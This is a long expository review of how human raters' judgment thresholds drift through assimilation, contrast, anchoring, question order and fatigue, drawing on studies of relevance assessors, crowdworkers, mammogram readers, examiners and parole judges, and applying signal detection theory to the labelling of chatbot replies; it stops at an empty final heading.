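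Even in very simple tasks, judgments shift both toward and away from earlier items and answers, often at the same time. *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies* (Treisman and Williams, 1984) describes a 1967 experiment in which people heard one of two tones and said whether it was the louder or the softer one. Without feedback, people were more likely to answer "loud" if they had just answered "loud", but less likely to if the previous tone had been the loud one. When people identified ten levels of loudness with feedback, their answers leaned toward the previous tone and away from tones two to five places back.

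An experiment by Howarth and Bulmer (1956) shows that answers themselves can have this influence. Every four seconds, a light flashed so faintly that people noticed it about half the time. They didn't know that its brightness never changed, and they tended to repeat their last answer. To test whether this happened because their eyesight or attention went through good and bad spells, the experimenters occasionally left out the flash three times in a row, which forced three "no" answers. People then leaned toward "no" as strongly as they did after three "no" answers of their own. Since the forced answers weren't a sign of a bad spell, such spells can't explain the leaning.

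### Criterion-setting theory

Treisman and Williams explain assimilation and contrast by two processes that adjust the threshold around a long-term setting. Tracking produces assimilation and is useful because events outside the laboratory tend to come in runs. A predator that has just glimpsed prey has a good chance of glimpsing it again, so it makes sense to lower the threshold after a "yes" and raise it after a "no". Stabilization produces contrast and guards against a badly placed threshold. If nearly everything lies above the threshold, the answers carry little information, and the threshold should move toward the items that are arriving.

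In the theory, each past answer leaves its own memory trace, which shrinks by a fixed amount with every new item until it is gone. The threshold for item t is

c(t) = c₀ − Σₖ max(Δ − kδ, 0) · J(t − k) + S(t)

Here c₀ is the long-term setting, J is +1 for a past "yes" and −1 for a past "no", and k counts back from the current item. The trace of each answer starts at size Δ and loses δ per item. S is the sum of the pulls toward recent items. Each pull is proportional to how far the item was from the threshold and usually fades more slowly than the trace of an answer.

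For Howarth and Bulmer's data, Treisman and Williams estimated a Δ of 0.276 and a δ of 0.068, in standard deviations of the impression. The last answer moves the threshold by 0.21, the one before it by 0.14 and the one before that by 0.07. With these values, people would report the same flash about 68% of the time after three "yes" answers and about 35% after three "no" answers.

Because the two processes act at different speeds, a run of similar items can move the threshold first one way and then the other. A rater might see ten harmful replies in a row, each two standard deviations above her initial threshold. Every "harmful" answer lowers her threshold by 0.2 for the next reply and by 0.1 for the one after. Every reply also pulls the threshold toward itself by 5% of the distance between them, and this pull shrinks by 0.005 with each item. Her threshold is 0.11 below its starting value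 after two replies and 0.37 above it after ten. An analysis of neighbouring items alone would show assimilation in her labels, while an analysis of her labels after a long run would show contrast.

Tracking is better supported than the theory as a whole. In a second experiment with 13 people, the previous answer had a clear effect on the threshold, and the previous item had no detectable effect of its own. But under the theory, either process can be weak or absent in a given task, so almost any result can be explained afterwards. In Treisman and Williams's first experiment, six of seven people showed assimilation when the same faint tone was present on every trial, and three of four showed contrast when there was no tone. The theory doesn't predict whether assimilation or contrast will dominate when someone rates chatbot replies.

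These reactions are modest. Treisman and Williams estimate that they account for 7–10% of the total variance in a detection task. At 10%, a rater whose d′ would be 1.5 with a steady threshold would have a measured d′ of about 1.4. That loss is small if the order is random, but the reactions do more damage when the order is systematic, because they then push many labels in the same direction.

Small reactions can also add up to a lasting shift. Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner (2014), in *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task*, trained five ferrets to report whether they heard a tone in noise and rewarded correct answers with water. Blocks of easy and hard trials alternated. The ferrets leaned toward "yes" in the hard blocks and toward "no" in the easy ones, and their bias levelled off within a few trials. A model in which only the last trial's outcome shifts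 the threshold reproduced this pattern. A miss makes the modelled animal readier to say "yes", and hard blocks cause more misses, so the bias toward "yes" persists. This supports the idea that people's shifts under changing base rates could also be sums of small reactions, although the ferrets, unlike many raters, got feedback on every trial.

People differ in how their last choice affects their next one. In *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making* (de Gee, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2025), 19 people decided thousands of times which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The correct side varied at random, and a sound after each choice indicated whether it was right. Even so, 15 of them tended to repeat their last choice, and the other four leaned slightly toward alternating. A drug that raises noradrenaline levels weakened these habits without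 a significant change in accuracy, d′ or c. A project that tracks only these overall measures could therefore miss a change in how raters' previous answers affect their next ones. Averaging over all raters can also hide the habits, since repeaters and alternators partly cancel out.

### Grading documents for search engines

Research on search engines offers a closer parallel to rating chatbot replies. To test a search engine, researchers pay assessors to read documents and grade how relevant each is to a query. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) reviews several experiments on whether document order affects the grades.

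Scholer and colleagues (2013) had assessors grade 48 documents for each of three queries on a four-point scale. The researchers varied whether the first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, then compared the groups' grades for the other 28. Assessors who started with low-relevance documents graded the later ones more generously. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this threshold priming in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*.

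The effect is in the direction of contrast, which fits a slow stabilizing process. It also fits range-frequency theory, since if the first 20 documents were poor, a mediocre one ranks near the top of those seen so far. Scholer's team argued that assessors recalibrate as they see documents of more varied relevance. If so, starting with a varied set of documents should reduce the effect.

Assessors may also save extreme grades for later items. In 1988 Eisenberg and Barry gave people 15 document descriptions on paper, in either increasing or decreasing order of relevance, and asked them to grade each from 1 to 7. The assessors were reluctant to give very high or very low grades early on, apparently for this reason, so they underrated the best documents when those came first. This hedging affects the cut-offs at the ends of the scale, so it differs from a general change in strictness.

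In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One of them gave 625 of the texts a 0 or a 100. The other two did not share this tendency to use the ends of the scale.

The length of the task may also matter. Huang and Wang (2004) repeated the comparison of increasing and decreasing order with 5 to 75 documents and found no order effect with either 5 or 75. They suspected that people with 75 paper documents were too tired to judge carefully. If they were right, the absence of an order effect in a long session doesn't necessarily mean that the judgments are reliable.

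In a much larger comparison, Sakai and colleagues collected eight labels for each of 32,375 query-document pairs, about 259,000 labels in all. Four labels per pair came from assessors who saw the documents in random order, and four from assessors who first saw the documents that many search engines had ranked highly. The assessors used three main grades, judged about 200 documents per query and could correct earlier labels.

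Time per document and agreement between assessors differed little between the two orders, although a smaller study, with only 240 pairs, had suggested that ranked order improves agreement. The order still affected the labels. When Sakai and colleagues used them to rank the search engines, the two orders could produce quite different rankings. Assessors who worked in ranked order tended to favour the popular documents, which they saw first.

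This result also conflicts with the hedging experiment, in which people underrated good documents that came early. Sakai and colleagues point to differences in the task, above all the hedging experiment's seven-point scale, on which an early 7 is hard to justify. With only "highly relevant", "relevant" and "nonrelevant" to choose from, assessors have less room to hold back. Another possibility is that assessors noticed that the documents near the top were usually good and gave them the benefit of the doubt, which would be a partly justified kind of tracking. Sakai and colleagues treat neither order as the source of correct labels, so their data show that order affects the labels but not which order is better.

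### Labels from crowdworkers

Crowdworkers, who label items online for small payments, usually work through a fixed batch. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined four sets of such labels with a simple regression:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × reference label + noise

The reference label comes from experts or, for translations, from the average of at least 15 workers. If workers judged each item on its own, β₁ would be zero. A positive β₁ means assimilation, and a negative one means that workers tend to switch.

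| Task | Form of answer | β₁ for the better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the second text follow from the first? | Yes or no | −0.17 |
| Which of two events came first? | One of two options | −0.57 |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | Score on a continuous scale | −0.01, not reliable |
| How well does a translation preserve the meaning? | 0–100 | +0.03 |

The first two coefficients are in log-odds and the last two are not, so the sizes of the first two can't be compared with those of the last two. For an evenly balanced item, −0.57 corresponds to choosing an option 43% of the time after having just chosen it and 57% of the time after having chosen the other. The coefficient of −0.17 corresponds to 48% and 52%. The headline task may show no effect because workers gave six other ratings between two ratings of the same emotion.

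Assimilation in the translation task looks tiny, but the regression probably understates it. All workers who judged a batch saw the translations in the same order, so their average score includes any influence they shared, which the regression then removes. Mathur and colleagues therefore also compared translations that followed a good one with translations that followed a poor one. With one worker per translation, those that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. Averaging removed only part of the gap because all the workers had seen the same preceding translation.

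Mathur and colleagues conclude that the bias from item order probably does not affect the rankings of whole translation systems, since each system's output appears after both good and bad translations. The scores of individual translations, which a model would learn from, remain biased. If each worker saw the translations in a separate random order, this bias would largely cancel out when the workers' scores were averaged.

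Among the better workers, the effect weakened with practice. The coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 translations to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Workers may rely on the previous score until they are familiar with the scale. Among workers whose scores were so poor that the project rejected them, the coefficient was around 0.2 throughout.

A shared order also complicates the results for the two tasks with negative coefficients. There were only as many pairs of neighbouring items as items, however many workers judged them. If a few confusing items followed one another by chance, every worker's labels would show the same accidental pattern. The reference label only partly corrects for this, because it records the right answer but not how tempting the wrong one is.

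Raters sometimes notice such effects themselves. One rater of the Estonian texts told Gailit and colleagues that after several subjective texts in a row, she may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next texts as more objective. Her account describes a contrast effect in ordinary labelling work, but the study did not test it.

Order can also cause errors through memory. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) consider volunteers who sort social media posts during disasters in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*. If a volunteer has just labelled many posts about donations, that label may come to mind too easily, and she may apply it to a post about something else. A category she hasn't used for an hour may not come to mind at all. Further training wouldn't help much in either case, since she already knows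 both categories. Pandey and colleagues recommend avoiding long stretches in which the mix of categories is far from its usual proportions. In a task with many labels, an analyst could easily mistake such a lapse for a change of threshold.

### The order of questions

Raters often answer several questions about each item, and the order of the questions can also affect their answers. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after a question about offensive language. The share marked offensive differed much less, at 35.4% and 33.8%.

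In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of the same task. Each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
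| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Since the tweets were the same and raters were randomly assigned to layouts, the layout must have caused most of these differences. Switching the order of the two questions for each tweet made little difference. In the two layouts with separate passes, raters used each label less often when it came in the second pass. They may have become stricter or tired; Kern and colleagues use tiredness to explain a related pattern in their data. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because raters saved effort by ticking one box and moving on.

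Kern and colleagues also trained a language model on the labels from each layout. Accuracy in recognizing hate speech, averaged over tweets with and without the label, ranged only from 68% to 70%. For offensive language it ranged from 77% to 80%, and was lowest with the single-screen labels. The models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. So a layout can change how many tweets raters flag without having much effect on how well a model learns to tell the tweets apart, though it could still affect the model's threshold for flagging them.

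### Judges, loan officers and random order

The crowdworkers who switched too often may have fallen for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that even a short sequence should reflect the overall odds. If "true" and "false" are equally likely, the sequences 00000 and 01010 each have a 1 in 32 chance, but the second looks more natural. Someone who has just answered "false" several times may therefore feel that a "true" is due. Mathur and colleagues cite Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), who found evidence of this fallacy in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, so experience and high stakes don't seem to rule it out.

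Records of real decisions are hard to interpret unless the order of the cases is random. If a court groups its cases by country, for example, 80% of applicants might have a strong case on half its days and 20% on the other half. A judge who decided every case correctly and ignored the previous one would then grant asylum 68% of the time after a grant and 32% of the time after a refusal. This pattern would look like a tendency to repeat her last decision, and it would hide a weak tendency to switch. When cases arrive in random order, the merits of one case don't predict the merits of the next, so any remaining connection between the decisions must come from the judge or from the rules she works under.

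Even when applications come in random order, a loan officer who tries to approve a fixed number a day will switch between approving and rejecting more often than chance, without any false belief about runs. Slow threshold drift can produce repeated decisions but not excessive switching, so under random order, excessive switching is more convincing evidence than repetition that one decision affects the next.

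Rating queues have the same problem if a project sorts chatbot replies by topic, model version or an automatic filter's uncertainty, because raters then see similar replies together.

### Anchors

An anchor is a value or an example that pulls later judgments toward it. Unlike the item rated just before, an anchor may stay in view or apply to a whole session. Possible anchors in labelling projects include a suggested label, an example in the guidelines, or a statement about how many items to expect in each category.

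Treisman and Williams's experiment without a tone shows how strong such expectations can be. The experimenters told people to expect a tone on about half the trials, and in the first block they played one so faint that people heard it about half the time. In the later blocks the tone became fainter over the first few trials and then disappeared, and nobody noticed. Three of the four participants kept reporting a tone on close to half of the trials, and the fourth did so somewhat less often. The instruction, the first block and an automatic adjustment of the threshold may all have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Raters who are told to expect a certain share of harmful replies may similarly keep reporting about that share after the true share changes.

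A slider's starting position and the examples shown to raters can also act as anchors, though they are easy to overlook. In the translation task that Mathur and colleagues analysed, the slider always started in the middle of the scale. Kern and colleagues showed all their raters the same definitions and sample tweets. Neither the starting position nor the samples varied, so we can't measure their effect on the labels from these data.

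A worked example in the guidelines could raise or lower later scores. An excellent sample reply might make later replies look worse, as the relevant documents did in Scholer's experiment. But guidelines usually show the correct score next to the sample, and that score may pull later ones toward it, as people's own previous answers do. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether raters remember the reply or its score.

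The case with the greatest practical importance is the suggested label. Kern and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly have language models label the data first and ask people to check the result, and they warn that people may rely too much on the suggestions. Signal detection theory makes it possible to work out what such reliance would do. Take a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold, and assume that a suggestion moves her threshold by 0.5 in its favour. She would label replies correctly this often:

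| | Suggestion correct | No suggestion | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 89% | 77% | 60% |
| Majority of three raters | 97% | 87% | 65% |

A wrong suggestion lowers the single rater's accuracy by 17 percentage points and a correct one raises it by only 12, even though both move her threshold by the same amount. An experiment that found this difference would therefore not show that people are more gullible when the suggestion is wrong. To test whether correct and wrong suggestions influence raters equally, researchers would have to plant some wrong suggestions at random and compare the shifts in threshold.

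In this example, moving toward the suggestions improves the rater's overall accuracy as long as more than 59% of them are correct. If 90% are correct and half the replies are harmful, her accuracy rises from 77% to 86%. By the formula for the best threshold, she should move by 1.46, almost three times as far as she does. The drawback is that her remaining errors now tend to coincide with those of the model that made the suggestions and of every other rater who saw them.

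This is especially damaging when the labels are used to evaluate the same model. A rater working without suggestions would agree with this 90%-correct model on 72% of the replies, compared with 85% for a rater who sees the suggestions. The model would appear to have improved by 13 points, although its answers are the same.

### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and several of these models also show threshold priming. Chen and colleagues gave four models batches of documents to grade from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents that were either all irrelevant or all highly relevant, and ended with four or eight documents whose true grade was 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models gave the same final documents higher grades when irrelevant ones came first. In the shortest batches, each of the four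 models did so for eight or nine of the ten queries. The larger Llama 2 model showed no clear difference in medium batches and slightly reversed the effect in the longest.

The resemblance to people may be superficial. These models received the whole batch in one prompt before they gave any grades, whereas a person usually grades each document before seeing the next. A model might be comparing the documents in the batch, which would raise the grade of a grade-2 document among irrelevant ones even if no threshold moved over time.

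Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce priming in GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models by instructing them to imitate particular personalities. No personality worked reliably for every model. Instructions to be highly agreeable reduced priming in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. The team did not measure accuracy, which matters because a model that gave every document a 2 would show no priming.

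All these models are several generations old by late 2026, and current ones may behave differently. But the results show that replacing people with a language model does not by itself make the threshold independent of the surrounding items. With a model, unlike with people, developers can grade each reply in a fresh prompt so that earlier replies don't affect the grade. Any examples in the prompt would still affect every grade.

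## Records of raters at work: fatigue, practice and time on task

Raters' judgments can also change because they have been working for a while. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War as the vigilance decrement, in which people notice fewer rare events as time passes.

### From the clock test to signal detection

Wartime radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging the observers to pay attention had no effect.

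In 1963 two teams applied signal detection theory to the problem. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people's thresholds had become stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that sensitivity (d′) had fallen. People responded about every 5 seconds in Mackworth and Taylor's task, compared with once a minute or less often in Broadbent and Gregory's. That difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because in 1965 Broadbent and Gregory had people respond to a flash every 3.5 seconds and still found no fall in d′.

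By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of the theory, had reviewed dozens of such studies. He found that thresholds consistently became stricter with time, and that this often explained the entire drop in detections. When d′ did fall, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then argued that d′ falls only if events come at least every 2.5 seconds or so and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that d′ declined in most of them, including many that did not meet both of Parasuraman's requirements.

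Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged this conclusion, partly because many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish the two explanations. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one such argument, that people become stricter because their motivation and effort change. Skinner and Giesbrecht point to a task in which detections drop within about three minutes, which is hard to attribute to exhaustion.

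Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, which is that people may stop looking. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold starts to leave one reply in five unread and marks it acceptable. Her hits fall from 77% to 62% and her false alarms from 23% to 18%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 1.21 and a c of 0.30, as if she had become less sensitive and stricter, even though she judges the replies she reads the same way as before.

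The clock test is also a poor model of most rating work. The jump of the hand lasts only a moment, whereas a chatbot's reply stays on the screen until the rater has decided, and raters usually set their own pace. Both conditions also hold for people who read medical scans, and there are very large records of their work.

### A million mammograms

In the English breast screening programme, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of these decisions by 360 experts on 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women. Another 2,046 developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis within three years, and the researchers counted these cancers as misses.

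The researchers used the computer's timestamps to divide each expert's work into sessions, counting 20 minutes without a decision as a break. At the start of a session, experts recalled 4.66% of women. This fell to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would be 28,400 recalls a year.

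The share of cancers that the experts caught did not measurably change. Medical researchers call this share sensitivity, but it is the hit rate, not d′. Because cancer is rare, the estimate is less precise than the size of the study suggests. The odds of detecting a cancer fell by about 0.2% for every five cases, which could easily be due to chance. Over 200 cases this would add up to a fall of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 21% to a rise of 3%.

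Because of this uncertainty, the study can't reliably show whether only the experts' threshold moved or their d′ also rose slightly. In the first session of the day, false alarms fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. Suppose the experts initially caught 80% of cancers. If only their threshold moved, signal detection theory with two equally wide curves predicts that they would later catch 76%. If they still caught 80%, their d′ must have risen from 2.52 to 2.65.

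Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour a threshold shift as the explanation. They suggest that experts recall so many women early in a session that the extra recalls mostly involve minimal signs of cancer, so becoming stricter removes many false alarms but few true detections. They propose that experts also stop searching sooner as the session goes on, as people do when targets are rare, which would explain the faster reading.

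The computer had presented many batches in reverse, and recall fell with position in both directions. The decline therefore can't be explained by women with suspicious mammograms being more likely to come up early. The researchers plotted this comparison only up to the 60th position, so it provides less evidence about very long sessions.

Recall also fell at later positions when the researchers compared positions only within sessions of at least a given length. They made this comparison because experts who choose long sessions might always recall fewer women. Those experts would make a larger share of the decisions at later positions, so average recall would fall even if nobody changed.

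Breaks partly reversed the change. After at least eight hours away, experts started at a recall rate of about 5%, which fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the rate started at 4.7% and ended at 3.2%. In a separate comparison of break lengths, experts were also less strict after a night away than after a break of less than an hour, so a short break seems to undo only part of the shift.

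### Norway and the trial of reading order

Norwegian records show a similar drift, but with a cost in missed cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists of mammograms from 610,104 women. They adjusted for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. Converting their published averages into d′ and c gives the following:

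| Position in the batch | Cancers caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Over 290 cases, the threshold rises by a quarter of a standard deviation while d′ hardly changes. Per 1,000 readings, the radiologists flagged 4.0 cancers at the 10th position and 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of 10%. The English results are compatible with a drop of that size, so the two sets of records may not conflict. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the same shift leads to more missed cancers in Norway because radiologists there strike a different balance between hits and false alarms.

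The true fall in hits could be larger than the Norwegian hit rates show. Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer, and they did not include cancers found between screenings. Both radiologists normally read the mammograms in the order they were taken. If both became stricter late in a batch and both missed a cancer, it would not count as a miss.

The order of cases was not always neutral either. In the first three positions of a batch, the radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings, almost twice the rate after the 66th position. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists sometimes read a case first because a coworker had pointed it out as suspicious. They left these positions out of the adjusted analysis, but moving such cases to the front would still leave fewer cancers in the rest of the batch.

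The English data come from a randomised trial that tried to exploit the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reasoned that two readers who follow the same order will be at their worst for the same women. If one reads the cases in reverse order, their lapses should fall on different women. They hoped this would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

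*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports that having the two readers view cases in opposite orders did not improve cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the confidence interval excludes the improvement the team had hoped for. Yet individual readers did drift, as their recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the 40th.

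Despite this drift, the two readers disagreed about as often when they read in opposite orders (3.43%) as when they read in the same order (3.48%). By a simple calculation, reversing one reader's order would add about 0.9 percentage points of disagreement if both readers had identical impressions of every mammogram and differed only in their current threshold, but only 0.01 if their false alarms were unrelated. The observed difference is much closer to the second figure, so readers who were both lenient at the start of a batch probably recalled different women. Raters in rating projects could also drift together by a similar amount with almost no effect on their agreement.

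*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. That would mean more false alarms later on, whereas the screening records show fewer. But workshops and clinics differ in their incentives and in how common cancer is, and time of day is not the same as time since a break.

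### Examiners

Examiners who mark essays and spoken answers resemble people who rate chatbots, because they apply a written scale to language. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 raters who marked the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days. The raters also marked some of the first day's work again at the end. Ten of them differed reliably in severity, or strictness, between the first and last days, so a single correction for each of them would have been wrong for part of the week.

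Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, examined a national writing test for 14-year-olds in England. They found that the raters as a group did not become significantly harsher or more lenient, but individual raters' severity was unstable over time. Such individual changes can't average out when each item is rated only once, as many chatbot replies are.

In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters when scoring speaking responses*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) had 72 raters score spoken answers from an English test. The raters' schedules differed in the length of the working day and of each uninterrupted session, and raters generally scored more accurately on shorter schedules. Because the experiment assigned the schedules, it is stronger evidence for fatigue than records in which raters choose when to stop. But lower accuracy isn't necessarily threshold drift,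 since a tired rater may score more erratically without becoming harsher or more lenient on average.

### The parole judges

The best-known claim about time on task comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to almost zero during a session, then returned to about 65% after the break. They suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easier option, which is to refuse.

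Critics soon disputed the assumption that case order was unrelated to merit. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) reported, from interviews with people involved in the hearings, that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break. Within each prison, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they won much less often than those with one. Danziger's team replied that the pattern remained after controlling for legal representation. That answers part of the objection, but a statistical adjustment can't make the order random, and lawyers may have influenced the order in other ways.

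In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that judges' planning around breaks could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings, even if the judges themselves didn't change. Rulings in the prisoner's favour took about seven minutes, compared with five for refusals. A judge who expects a case to run into the break may put it off until afterwards, so quick refusals fill the last places before the break. Sessions with many cases are also likely to have many quick refusals, which lowers the average share of favourable rulings at the later positions.

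The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. If the cases were equally strong throughout, the judges' threshold would have to move by about two standard deviations to produce a fall from 65% to 5%. The Norwegian radiologists' threshold moved by a quarter of a standard deviation over 290 cases. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly hungry judges*, that a mental effect this strong would be obvious in everyday life. The judges may have become somewhat stricter before breaks, but these records are not good evidence of how much.

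### What annotators' timestamps reveal

Labelling software often records the time of each decision, but few researchers have published analyses of these logs. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues analysed one such log in detail in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026). Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets.

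Agreement fell steeply. The researchers measured it with a form of kappa that compares the observed share of matching labels, P, with the share that people would get by picking among k labels at random:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets at first and 68% at the end. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. This is consistent with the students' thresholds for "negative" moving apart, but kappa can't show whose threshold moved or in which direction. Comparing each student's share of negative labels from batch to batch would be a useful first check.

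The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But a less even mix of labels also produces longer runs. If each label is independent of the last, the average run length is about

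1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the share of label i. The overall mix in the final dataset, with 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, gives 1.6. A mix of 10%, 30% and 60% gives 1.85. So if a student merely became stricter about calling tweets negative and used "neutral" more, her runs could lengthen by as much as the ones in the log, even if she read every tweet carefully.

Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. Tweets they disagreed on took them about as long as the others.

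The best predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and that their standards have had less opportunity to diverge. However, the gaps were also much longer in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and end-of-semester work, so the log can't be used to separate the effect of the gap from that of lower motivation or a busier timetable. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side.

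A more direct measure is possible when the right answers are known. Mou and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as cat, truck and ship. Average accuracy was about 95%. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for only 18 workers, or 0.7%. If every worker had been 95% accurate throughout, chance would have produced only one or two drops this large, although the scores of less accurate workers vary more by chance.

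These individual records differ widely. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% accuracy between roughly the 100th and 120th images and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops.

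Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, so such checks can miss a serious lapse. The average over all workers would also hide these lapses. They are probably failures of attention, since a stricter threshold for "cat" could hardly reduce someone to 15% accuracy on a ten-way choice. The sessions contained only 200 easy images, so they are weak evidence about a full day of reading chatbot replies.

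### Practice and changed minds

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) reports that labelling time typically drops quickly over the first documents, as people learn the task, and then levels off. It also cites crowdsourcing studies in which labels became more reliable toward the end of a session, whereas fatigue would be expected to make them less reliable. A project that discards a rater's fastest or late-session labels as careless may therefore lose some of her best ones.

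Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, measured learning by having people label the same texts twice. Their 25 annotators included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. They looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

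Annotators marked almost the same total number of techniques in the two rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but on average only 65% of the original labels were repeated in the second. They used the category "liking" 25% less often and "labeling", a technique with a more specific definition, 46% more often. Experts marked slightly more techniques per dialogue the second time, while the other annotators marked slightly fewer. The overall rate of positive labels would have shown almost no drift, although the annotators had changed many of their decisions.

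Some of these changes were surely noise, but there were also signs of learning. The annotators worked faster and became more confident, and the experts agreed with one another slightly more, although agreement in the whole group hardly changed. The annotators also found the second round more demanding and rated their own performance lower, which Markiewicz and colleagues interpret as growing awareness of their mistakes.

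The researchers then tested whether the later labels were more useful as examples for a language model. They gave the model 30 labelled examples and measured how well its labels for other dialogues matched the annotators'. The average overlap was 0.521 when the examples had labels from the first round and 0.536 when they had labels from the last. This small improvement doesn't establish that the later labels were closer to the truth. The same annotators had produced the test labels between the two rounds, after a meeting in which the researchers answered their questions. The final labels may match the test labels better simply because both came after that meeting.

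### Fatigue and its rivals

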